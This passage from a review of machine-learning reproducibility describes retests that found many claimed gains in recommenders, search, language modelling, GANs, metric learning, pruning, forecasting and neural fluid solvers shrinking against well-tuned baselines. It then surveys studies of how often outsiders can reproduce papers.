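| Pinterest, hit rate at 10 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.868 |

On the song data, retuning raised iALS's score by almost half, moving it from below nearly every neural method to above all of them. On MovieLens 20M, it matched Mult-VAE, the one clear neural success of the 2019 study; both had a recall at 20 of 0.395. But some newer relatives of Mult-VAE still scored higher. The best, RecVAE, reached 0.414, so neural models did make progress on that dataset, even against a well-tuned baseline.

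The earlier iALS scores show that careful groups can reproduce a result that understates a method. On MovieLens 1M, the Bari team used the 2019 study's settings and reproduced its hit rate for iALS to within about 0.001, but the method could do much better. Rendle and his co-authors noticed that a method's inventors had usually produced its best scores. Their own work fit this pattern, since one of them, Yehuda Koren, had helped invent iALS. Comparing tuning budgets doesn't account for the advantage of knowing a method well.

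### Methods that use the order of events

Sequential recommenders predict a user's next item from the order of their past items. Two of the best known, SASRec and BERT4Rec, use the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. SASRec learns to predict each item from the ones before it, while BERT4Rec learns to fill in items hidden at random places in the sequence, using the items on both sides. The 2019 BERT4Rec paper reported an NDCG at 10 that was 5% to 14% higher than SASRec's on four datasets.

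Researchers disagreed about whether BERT4Rec outperformed SASRec. Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, went through the 370 papers that cited BERT4Rec and found 40 peer-reviewed ones that compared the two models, with 134 comparisons between them. BERT4Rec won 86 of these on every measure, SASRec won 32, and 16 were mixed. Results conflicted even on the same dataset, MovieLens 1M, where BERT4Rec was 10% ahead in the original paper but 47% behind in a later one.

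Differences in training time mostly explain why published comparisons of BERT4Rec and SASRec disagree. Petrov and Macdonald ran the original BERT4Rec code with its default settings on MovieLens 1M and got an NDCG at 10 of 0.081, against 0.108 for SASRec, so anyone who did the same would have concluded that SASRec was better. The default stops after 400,000 training steps, which took about 44 minutes on their machine. Reaching the published recall took nearly 11 hours of training, and reaching the published NDCG took 21 hours. The version in RecBole, a popular library of recommenders, scored 0.055. Petrov and Macdonald's own version, which trains until the validation loss stops improving, scored up to 0.152.

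By training BERT4Rec for long enough, Petrov and Macdonald matched its published recall to within 5% on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of Amazon beauty products, their best attempts stayed about 23% short. So BERT4Rec's claim largely held, and some later papers had beaten only an undertrained copy of it. Petrov and Macdonald found that a fully trained BERT4Rec equals or beats several models published after it.

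They ran SASRec in a single configuration, using 50-dimensional embeddings and the last 50 items of each history. On MovieLens 1M, it trained for about five minutes, while their best BERT4Rec trained for 48. They make a convincing case against undertrained baselines, but their results don't show how well SASRec could perform.

Faulty reimplementations cause as much trouble as short training. GRU4Rec, a 2015 model that reads a visitor's clicks one by one and predicts the next, is a common baseline. Its official code uses Theano, which its developers have abandoned, so many people have rewritten the model for newer frameworks. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) compared six of these rewrites with the official version.

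One of the six rewrites, in Microsoft's Recommenders collection, shares little with GRU4Rec apart from its name. It scores items so slowly that its example ranks only 50. Each of the other five lacked at least one feature that matters for accuracy, and four also had serious bugs. One, for example, carried its memory of a finished session into the next visitor's session. Hidasi and Czapp tuned the official version on each of five shopping datasets and gave the rewrites the same settings where they supported them. The table shows recall at 20 on two of the datasets, with the rewrites changed only as needed to make them run.

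| Version | Yoochoose | RetailRocket |
|---|---|---|
| Official GRU4Rec | 0.680 | 0.495 |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 0.667 | 0.383 |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 0.639 | 0.315 |
| Recpack | 0.621 | 0.244 |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 0.386 | 0.044 |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 0.117 | 0.062 |

Fixing the bugs in GRU4REC-pytorch raised its recall on Yoochoose to 0.427 but did not close the gap with the full official code. The official code got only 0.458 when cut down to the same features, so most of the remaining gap comes from the features GRU4REC-pytorch lacks.

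Hidasi is a co-inventor of GRU4Rec, and he and Czapp chose the settings to suit the official code, so tuning each version separately might have narrowed some of the gaps, though it could hardly have closed one of 91%. Most papers don't mention which version they ran, so it is unknown how many published comparisons these copies have spoiled. Hidasi and Czapp have since released versions for current frameworks that they checked against the original. In 2025, Betello, Purificato and colleagues still complained of poor reproducibility in work on sequential models in *A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems*.

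### Graph-based and intent-aware models

Retests of a single famous method reveal little about the average new paper. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach instead searched for every recent paper of one type, as the 2019 team had. For *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, they found 88 papers on recommenders that infer a user's intent, and kept the 13 that proposed a top-n method in a leading conference or journal within the previous four years. They got the code of five (38%) to run, compared with 39% in the 2019 study. All five were published after that study, and each performed worse than at least one older method without a neural network.

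The first, DGCF, treats users and items as a graph and splits their embeddings into parts, one for each intent. The paper reported a recall at 20 of 0.179 on the Gowalla data. The released code, run with the only hyperparameters supplied, gave 0.133. Better settings from another group brought it close to the published score, so the original result was roughly right despite the faulty released settings. But RP3beta, a random-walk method from 2017, got 0.183. The gap was much wider on Amazon book data, where RP3beta got 0.068 against a published 0.039 for DGCF.

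The second, KGIN, adds a graph of facts about the items. Its code usually gave lower scores than the paper reported, but on the Last-FM music data its recall was more than twice the published figure. The researchers found that the data split had leaked information between the training and test data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users. After they merged the two parts, removed the duplicates and made a new split, several simple methods beat KGIN.

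The KGIN paper also gave every model embeddings of 64 numbers "for a fair comparison". The retest rightly calls this a methodological error, since different methods need different sizes and using one size for all can handicap the baselines. iALS, for example, did best on MovieLens 20M with 2,048 numbers.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Recommender researchers adapted them to produce a user's likely interactions. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, retested such models from SIGIR 2023 and 2024. According to the version dated 2026, well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat even the scores the original papers reported, so a faulty rerun of the diffusion models can't explain the result.

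They also doubt that the technique suits the task. An image generator is useful because it can produce many different plausible pictures, but the usual top-n test rewards a single ranking that places a few hidden items near the top. The models they examined had also kept very little of their ability to generate. This argument applies only to the standard task, so diffusion might still help where variety has some value. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a common framework with public code for testing diffusion recommenders, may make this easier to test. Its developers report that several practical factors substantially affect how well these models perform.

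### Recommenders built on language models

Some recommenders that use large language models are meant to offer benefits other than accuracy. User Profile Recommendation, a 2024 method, uses a language model to summarise a user's past reviews in a short profile. A second model then predicts the user's rating of an item from that profile. The user can read the profile and, in principle, correct it to get different recommendations.

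Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed the original paper's main numbers. On Amazon film reviews, the typical error of the predicted ratings was 0.952, compared with the published 0.944, and five more random seeds gave nearly the same result. Matrix factorisation did better, at 0.925, but this is consistent with the original paper, which had also reported it doing better and claimed only that its own method was competitive.

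The two researchers then tested whether the system personalises at all. The original test had only reordered items in each user's test data, which the user had already chosen and reviewed. The researchers instead hid one such item among 99 that the user had never touched, so a random ranking would place it at the 50th percentile on average. A form of matrix factorisation trained for ranking placed it at the 81st, and ranking by popularity placed it at the 70th. The language-model system placed it at the 54th when given item titles and at the 51st, no better than chance, when also given descriptions.

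Editing the profile, the feature that set the method apart, barely worked either, although every headline number reproduced. Changing a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers raised the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films by similar amounts, so the ranking hardly changed. The researchers blame the training objective, which taught the model to predict ratings for items people had already picked, but not which items a person would pick.

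XRec, another 2024 system, uses a language model to write explanations of recommendations. Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, confirmed that it writes a different explanation for each case, but not that it consistently beats older systems. In the original paper's results for Amazon books, an older system called PETER had higher precision on a measure of similarity to the real text, 0.428 against 0.419 for XRec, so the claim that XRec consistently did better was already too broad. The 2025 team replaced the proprietary model that had judged the explanations with an open one and ran some of the tests on only 300 examples, so small differences from the original scores mean little.

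### Does the 2019 pattern persist?

Results for ordinary top-n recommendation, which uses records of who used what, have not held up better since 2019. The clearest evidence comes from the intent-aware and diffusion studies, which cover papers published after the 2019 warning and found that complex models still lost to simpler ones. Researchers who published later had little excuse for not knowing about the problem. The Google paper on NCF alone had 365 citations by February 2026, by Said and Bellogín's count.

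Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach worked on both of those studies and the 2019 one, which means much of this evidence depends on one group's choices. Those choices seem defensible, since the group used the original authors' code and data, and the Google and Bari teams independently reached the same conclusion about NCF. Some results did hold up. RecVAE kept its lead on MovieLens 20M against a much stronger iALS, and BERT4Rec performed better than many later papers had reported.

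Neural models may have their strongest case where the order of events matters, but the retests of BERT4Rec and GRU4Rec don't establish that. Petrov and Macdonald's only non-neural competitor was a basic matrix factorisation that ignores order, and Hidasi and Czapp compared GRU4Rec only with reimplementations of it. Neither pair tested a well-tuned simple method that uses the sequence, such as a nearest-neighbour search over past sessions. Most of the models retested in 2019 lost to well-tuned simple methods.

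## Do other subfields show the same pattern?

Other subfields largely show the same pattern. Researchers who retested work on search engines, language models, image generators, image similarity, forecasting and fluid simulation found that many reported gains shrank or disappeared once they tuned the older methods properly or chose better ones for comparison. The most important exception is in search engines, where, after two decades of doubtful gains, a neural method made an advance that other teams confirmed within weeks.

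### Search engines

Ad hoc retrieval is the task of ranking a fixed collection of documents for a new query. Researchers usually test systems on collections from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conferences, where teams run their systems on the same documents and queries and assessors mark which documents are relevant. The standard score is average precision. It is the average, over all relevant documents, of the precision of the list down to each one, with zero for any the system missed. Precision is the fraction of listed documents that are relevant. If a query has three relevant documents and a system ranks two of them 1st and 4th and misses the third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

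In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected the scores reported in papers at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments showed gains, often statistically significant ones, but the team found little evidence that ad hoc retrieval had improved over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC evaluations. In a workshop paper on the same problem, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues found that only three of 108 papers beat the best automatic system from the matching TREC evaluation. On one TREC collection, the free search engine Terrier scored 0.248, and only four of the results published since its release in 2005 were better. Scores on a web search task from TREC 2003 kept rising, however.

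Many papers can each report a significant gain without any overall progress, because each compares its idea with a baseline that lacks it. Suppose a plain system scores 0.22, and ten papers each add a different trick and reach 0.25. If the tricks all use the same clue in the text, combining them still gives 0.25, and a good system may have reached that score before any of the papers came out. Gains do sometimes combine, as one later study of varied search results found after better tuning.

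Lin (2018), a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, made a similar complaint about neural rankers in an opinion piece. He pointed to two recent papers whose neural models beat their own baselines but did no better than well-tuned keyword search. He then helped Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) test the complaint. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* gathered the best average precision from each of 109 papers that used one TREC collection, Robust04. In 60% of them, it was lower than the score of RM3 with default settings. RM3 is an old technique that takes words from the top results of a first search, adds them to the query and searches again. The highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other matters, so these counts slightly overstate the field's weakness.

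Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models could improve a strong baseline. They tuned RM3 to a score of 0.3033, which beat 86 of the 109 papers, and had five neural models reorder its results. Only DRMM raised the score significantly, to 0.3152. The other four scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051. The team used one toolkit's versions of the models and only 249 queries, so the models might have done better with more data. But according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), another team got the same result with different code and more models.

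Researchers then applied BERT to search. Google had already trained this language model on large amounts of ordinary text. On 2 January 2019, the best entry on the public leaderboard for MS MARCO, a set of real queries to Microsoft's Bing, scored 0.281. The score is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. Five days later, a BERT system scored 0.359 on the same test, 28% higher. At least two other teams confirmed BERT's effectiveness within weeks. In that year's TREC evaluation, BERT-based systems from different teams did substantially better than earlier neural ones. A weak baseline was unlikely to explain such a large gain on a shared leaderboard. Lin withdrew his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021).

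Lin seems to have been right both times. Most of the early neural rankers had not shown progress, and BERT did.

### Language modelling

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, and is usually scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. By 2017, researchers had reported that newer designs beat the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text in order and keeps a memory of what came before. These designs included the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was found by an automated search through thousands of candidates.

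In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three designs with the same automatic tool. The table shows test perplexity on two standard text collections for models with about 24 million weights (28 million for the published LSTM).

| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
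| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the older design, did better on both datasets. With 10 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 59.6 on Penn Treebank, beating the published 62.4 of a NAS model more than five times its size. The researchers considered a gap of 1.0 statistically robust, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is real but small. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were practically tied, although the researchers trained their models for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had.

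Settings also transferred badly between datasets. A 24-million-weight LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with the best settings for Penn Treebank, and retuning improved its score to 65.9 (lower is better). That improvement is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the table, so a researcher who copied a baseline's settings from another dataset could have got almost any ranking.

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a model. The Transformer has since displaced all three designs, so the ranking no longer matters much, but the amount of tuning needed to establish it still does. The tool needed about 1,500 trials to tune one model, which was feasible for networks this small, but nobody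 could afford 1,500 full training runs of a large modern language model.

In *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2023) suggest an easier check. They write that fully reproducing published results is often very difficult and sometimes impossible, and they ask researchers to release the probabilities their model gives to each word of the validation and test sets. Others could then average these with the probabilities from existing models and immediately see whether the new model adds anything. Armstrong and his colleagues asked the same question about search. Combining models this way improved the best known results by up to 10%, which suggests that a model can add something new even if it is not the best.

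### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed many variants, most of them with a new loss function, the quantity that training minimises. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them.

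The team scored the variants by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a trained image classifier to extract features from real and generated images, then measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of their features. A lower score is better. All but one variant used the same network design, and the team tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each variant on each dataset. They then retrained the best setting 50 times with different seeds. Repeating the whole study would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

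With enough tuning, most variants reached similar scores, and a poor variant with a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget. The researchers found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original 2014 paper.

The study's results do show some progress after the 2014 GAN. The Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, had a lower average FID than the 2014 version on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits and small on a set of everyday photos, but large on pictures of clothing (21.5 against 26.5) and faces (41.3 against 55.0). A revised Wasserstein GAN, meant to train more stably, did even better on faces (30.0) but much worse on digits (20.3 against 6.7). A paper could therefore have shown almost any of these methods winning by choosing the right dataset.

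Lucic and colleagues used one modest network and small images, and they warned that larger networks might bring out larger differences. Tests with *StudioGAN* (2022), a library for rebuilding 30 existing GANs, did find differences between the large later models. StyleGAN2, for example, tended to make more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN. The StudioGAN paper also reported that, five years after the first study, some practices in the field still caused unfair comparisons and reproducibility problems.

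### Image similarity

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, so that a program can find things such as other photos of the same product. Most of the research proposes new loss functions, which are often compared with two from 2006, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, and some claimed to beat the triplet loss by nearly 50%.

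In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019. They trained the same network with each loss, tried 50 settings per loss, chose among them without looking at the test set, and averaged ten final runs. On a collection of bird photos, the 2006 contrastive loss found an image of the right species first 68.1% of the time, and no newer loss did better. On cars, the best newer loss reached 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive loss, and on products 76.2% compared with 73.1%. Those gains are larger than the noise between runs, but far smaller than the doubling reported in the original papers.

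Some earlier papers used a stronger starting network for their own method than for its competitors. Before any training on the bird images, one common network, ResNet50, already found the right species 48.7% of the time, against 41.1% for GoogleNet, so a new loss could look good just because it ran on the better network. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the best test score reached during training.

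The old losses had bad scores partly because most later authors copied low scores from earlier papers instead of running the losses themselves. Many of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch. With a batch of 32 images, that code would have learned from 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set a key hyperparameter of the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

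The retest also had a weakness, because it kept the batch size at 32. FastAP, a 2019 loss function that did poorly at that size, caught up with the others on the bird photos when the team raised the batch size to 256.

### Network pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network and reduces the compute needed to run it. Typically, researchers score each weight, most simply by its absolute size, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and train the rest a little longer to recover lost accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) tried to determine from 81 papers which technique works best, and concluded that this was not possible.

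The pruning papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Most reported at most three points on the curve of network size against accuracy. If one method removes 90% of the weights and loses half a point of accuracy, and another removes 80% and loses a fifth of a point, those results don't show which is better. Some papers also reintroduced older ideas, including an influential 2015 paper that chose which weights to remove by a method dating from 1989.

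Still, many papers agree that pruning can shrink a network a lot with little or no loss of accuracy. Many methods also beat removing weights at random, at least when they remove a lot of them. Plotting the published results together suggested that switching to a better network design usually helps more than pruning. Pruning itself works, but the ranking of the methods is in doubt. Blalock and colleagues released ShrinkBench, a standard set of tests, but *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) was still about the fairness of pruning comparisons.

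### Time-series forecasting

Long-term forecasting predicts many future values of a series, such as electricity use over the next few days. After the Transformer succeeded with language, researchers adapted it to this task in several papers, one of which won a best paper award at a major conference in 2021. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five of these models with linear models they called "embarrassingly simple".

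The simplest model is X̂ = WX, where X holds the past values, W is a single matrix of weights, and X̂ holds the forecasts. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the past values. Predicting the next 96 hours from the last 336 takes 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. One variant first separates the trend from the rest with a moving average, and another subtracts the last value before forecasting and adds it back afterwards.

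On nine standard datasets, the linear models usually had 20% to 50% lower squared error than the best Transformer. In 96-step forecasts of electricity use, the linear error was 0.140 and the Transformer error was 0.193. For road traffic, the errors were 0.410 and 0.587. FEDformer, the best of the Transformers, nearly tied the linear models on one set of temperature readings, with an error of 0.376 against 0.374. In 96-step forecasts of exchange rates, repeating the last known value gave an error of 0.081, against 0.148 for the best Transformer.

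The Transformer papers compared their models with older methods that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in, so errors accumulate. Most of the Transformers predicted all the steps at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference, rather than the Transformer, accounted for much of the reported gain. Results from their linear models, which also predict all the steps at once, support this. Giving most of the Transformers a longer history did not reduce their errors, which is odd for models that are supposed to learn from long histories.

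Zeng and colleagues limited their conclusion to the existing benchmarks and offered the linear models only as a baseline. The survey *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) cites both the linear models' win and state-of-the-art results for Transformers in retail demand, energy load and finance. Both findings could be right, since the 2022 test did not cover newer Transformers or series without a clear trend or cycle. But a report that a Transformer is the best at forecasting is weak evidence unless its baselines include a linear model that predicts all the steps at once.

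### Fluid equations

Outside the usual machine learning tasks, some researchers train neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change over space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and compute the answer step by step, and a finer grid makes them more accurate but slower. Neural solvers learn from the output of standard solvers and aim to give accurate enough answers much faster.

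McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. They checked whether these 76 made the comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these checks, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

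The first rule matters because a standard solver can also run quickly if it is allowed a larger error. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid with a tiny error, and a neural solver takes one second with a 1% error. The neural solver looks 100 times faster, but if the standard solver can reach a 1% error on a coarse grid in half a second, it is twice as fast as the neural solver at the same accuracy.

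The pair then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the neural one. The table shows five of the ten.

| Equation | Citations by July 2023 | Neural solver, as published | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes (fluid flow), 2D | 941 | up to 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Advection, 1D | 911 | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Navier-Stokes, 2D | 429 | up to 80× faster | slightly slower |
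| Burgers', 1D | 12 | 22–75× faster | 4–10× slower |
| Poisson, 2D | 2 | 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unreported negative results. Physics-informed neural networks, another way to solve these equations, are well known to be much slower than standard solvers, but only 12% of a random sample of 60 articles about them mentioned relative speed anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed their method was faster, 80% said so in the abstract. Researchers seem to report speed when it makes their method look good. McGreivy and Hakim note that other causes are possible, and that their review covers only fluid-related problems, up to April 2023.

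More recent work has not settled how useful neural solvers are. *FD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for fluid simulation, compared neural solvers with a standard solver on coarser grids and reported speed-ups of several hundred times, because the neural models can take much larger time steps. That advantage may not hold against a different standard method. In the first row of the table, McGreivy and Hakim replaced the same type of solver on a 64 × 64 grid with a different one on a 7 × 7 grid, and the speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) takes the opposite view from *FD-Bench*.

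*Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) followed the equal-accuracy rule by coarsening the standard solver until it was only as accurate as the paper's own model. The model was still faster, but by a smaller margin than earlier papers had claimed. The paper also reports that many existing neural solvers are slower than standard ones under this test. It says McGreivy and Hakim found only a "marginal 7% speedup" for the best models, which looks like a misreading of the sevenfold speed-up in the table.

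*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) retests one neural solver. The code ran on all five test problems, but on every non-trivial one the error was 2 to 40 times higher than published. On two problems it was still lower than the published errors of competing neural models, which the review did not retrain. The original paper had not compared its solver with a standard method. The review did, and found that the neural solver never made up for its training time. Even counting only the network's own computation, it would have to solve about 16 million problems to do so.

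The 79% figure is now a standard warning in the field, and *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) uses it as its main example of how weak baselines and incomplete accounting of computation lead to exaggerated claims. The review attributes the problem to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods. This explanation fits violations of the second rule, because choosing an efficient solver takes experience, but coarsening a grid does not.

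### How researchers choose what to retest

Even together, these studies do not give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because researchers retest areas they already doubt. Lin had published his complaint about neural rankers before he and his colleagues counted the papers. Musgrave and colleagues list similar earlier work on image classification, pruning, search, recommenders and GANs, all areas that someone had already come to doubt.

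Suppose progress is illusory in four of a field's twenty subfields. Critics with good instincts retest five subfields, including all four of those. Four out of five retests then find illusory progress, although the true share is one in five. If the critics chose badly, the share among retests might be close to the true one, but nobody can tell from the retests alone how well they chose.

Publication probably adds to the bias. McGreivy and Hakim argue that researchers and conferences favour positive results, but a retest is more exciting when the original result fails. A team that spends months confirming that the best method is the best has a dull paper to publish. BERT's success in search needed no critical study, because other teams confirmed it by using it.

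Retests may also be biased because methods with missing code or data are hard to retest, as the 2019 recommender study found. This bias could work in either direction. If authors who share everything are more careful than the rest, for example, the retests make the field look better than it is.

Reviews that included every paper meeting fixed criteria are more reliable, but only within their own area. The 79% is a fair estimate for articles that claim to solve fluid equations faster. The seven losses out of ten reruns are weaker evidence, even for those articles, because McGreivy and Hakim mainly picked highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. Estimating a rate for the whole field would require a random sample of its papers, including those nobody doubts.

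## How often can outsiders reproduce a paper, and what stops them?

In large manual surveys, outsiders reproduced from about 8% to about 64% of papers. Most of the spread comes from what each team counted as success and how long it kept trying. The teams took papers in bulk instead of targeting a suspect subfield, so their surveys largely avoid the selection problem of the critical retests. But each survey covers only part of the literature, and one that people often cite for machine learning isn't about machine learning.

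### Finding the code and running it

In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) explain that their study began when they wanted to test a claim in a computer security paper. They asked its authors for the program, and the only one who replied had "few recollections of the work". The authors' university could not find the source code and asked for $2,263.66 to search for and release the authors' emails.

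The pair then collected 601 papers from ACM conferences and journals, mostly from 2012, to see how many had code that others could use. They dropped papers whose results did not depend on code or needed unusual hardware, and some that would have meant emailing the same authors twice. That left 402 papers, according to the longer report on the study, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015). Students looked for the code online and emailed the authors if they found none. One student then had 30 minutes to build each program, or turn its source code into something a computer can run. If that failed, another student could take as long as necessary.

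The students built the code of 32.3% of the papers within half an hour and 48.3% in the end. Counting programs that the students could not build but the authors said would build raises the figure to 54.0%. The 48.3% is a share of the 402 papers, many of which shared no code, although Coakley and colleagues describe it as executing the code of 48.3% of 601 papers that shared code. The students stopped once a program had built and did not check any published results. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* rechecked the builds and found 34 systems that did build although the study had listed them as failures, and none that failed to build although the study had listed them as successes. It is unclear how many of these corrections reached the published percentages.

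Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) also compared results in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They collected all 744 papers they could find that used machine learning, from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298 of them (40%), followed the instructions, and spent at most an hour per paper on setup and repairs. The work still took about eight person-years.

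The code of 56% of those 298 papers did not run. Slides from the Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research (2024) break down the rest: the code ran and gave the published results for 20% of the 298, gave different results for 4%, and worked but lacked parameters for 22%. About 60 papers were therefore reproduced, or 8% of the original 744. A more patient team would surely have reproduced some of the others.

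### Writing the program again

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports that between 2012 and 2017 he tried to reimplement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about speed, so a claimed 700-fold gain passed if he got 300-fold. When a paper ranked its method against others, he wanted about 90% of the new method's rankings to match. By these rules he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

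He also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest association was with readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read the paper before he had a complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that took one reading. This measure is partly circular, since he would also reread a paper because it was hard to implement.

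Raff reproduced papers more often if they specified their hyperparameters or had more tables, and less often if they had more equations per page. He also had less success with mostly theoretical papers than with empirical ones. Papers with detailed pseudocode (a program sketched in near-English) or no pseudocode did well, while those with a terse list of steps did badly. The year of publication made no difference, so he found no sign that the problem was getting worse. Papers with released code did no better than those without, which is less surprising because he didn't read the code.

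Raff emailed authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Gundersen and co-authors wrote in 2024 that contacting authors raised Raff's rate from 63.5% to 84%, but the higher figure is only the rate among papers whose authors replied. The authors' help may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, because authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder.

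His 63.5% success rate is probably higher than a typical outsider's. He did all the work himself, chose papers that interested him, and wanted many of the methods for a software library he was building. Some methods were famous enough to have lecture notes explaining them. He also had no deadline, and one paper took him four and a half years, on and off.

### Papers with and without shared code

The lowest commonly cited figure for AI research, 26%, measures how well papers document their work, not how often they can be reproduced. It comes from *State of the Art* (2018), in which Gundersen and Kjensmo checked 400 papers from two general AI conferences, 325 of them empirical, without rerunning any experiments. They looked for 16 items in three groups: method, data and experiment. The broadest score is the average of the shares of items present in each group. A paper with two of the five method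 items, one of the four data items and three of the seven experiment items would score (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.43)/3 = 0.36.

The average score was 0.24, and no paper got credit for every item. The 26% is the average for the method items alone. For many items, Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit only for an explicit mention, so a paper that made its goal obvious without calling it a goal got no credit for that item. The scores are useful for comparing years, but they don't show how many results would fail to reproduce. Raff nevertheless compared his 63.5% with their "26% reproducibility".

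In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They rejected eight because the data or hardware was out of reach, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data available (86%) and five of the 15 with only data (33%).

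The qualifier "at least partly" is important. Papers usually contain several experiments, and the team called a paper a full success if its experiments gave the same numbers or supported the same conclusions. If some agreed and some failed, it was a partial success. Five of the seven papers with code were full successes, compared with one of the 15 without. The study's totals match its table of individual experiments only if you exclude unfinished experiments. For one of the five full successes, the team completed one of ten experiments. One partial success, a paper without code, had 68 experiments, of which the team completed about eight and confirmed one.

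| Study | Papers | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | 402, computer systems | Students found and built the code | 48% |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 744, machine learning in security | Code ran and gave the published results | 8% |
| Raff | 255, machine learning | New code confirmed 75% of claims | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22, highly cited AI with open data | At least one experiment agreed | 50% |

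The criteria alone can change the reproduction rate a lot. Of the 744 security papers, 40% had code and 8% had matching results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) puts the share with code that ran at roughly 18%. Gundersen and his co-authors could have reported 20% if they had counted only full successes among all 30 papers they picked. Effort also affects the rate. Raff rewrote everything from scratch and did far better than a team that had the code, presumably in large part because the team stopped after an hour.

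None of the four rates measures how often a claimed improvement holds up. A paper with badly tuned baselines could pass even Raff's test, which checked how a method ranked against competing methods.

### The estimate for 56,800 papers

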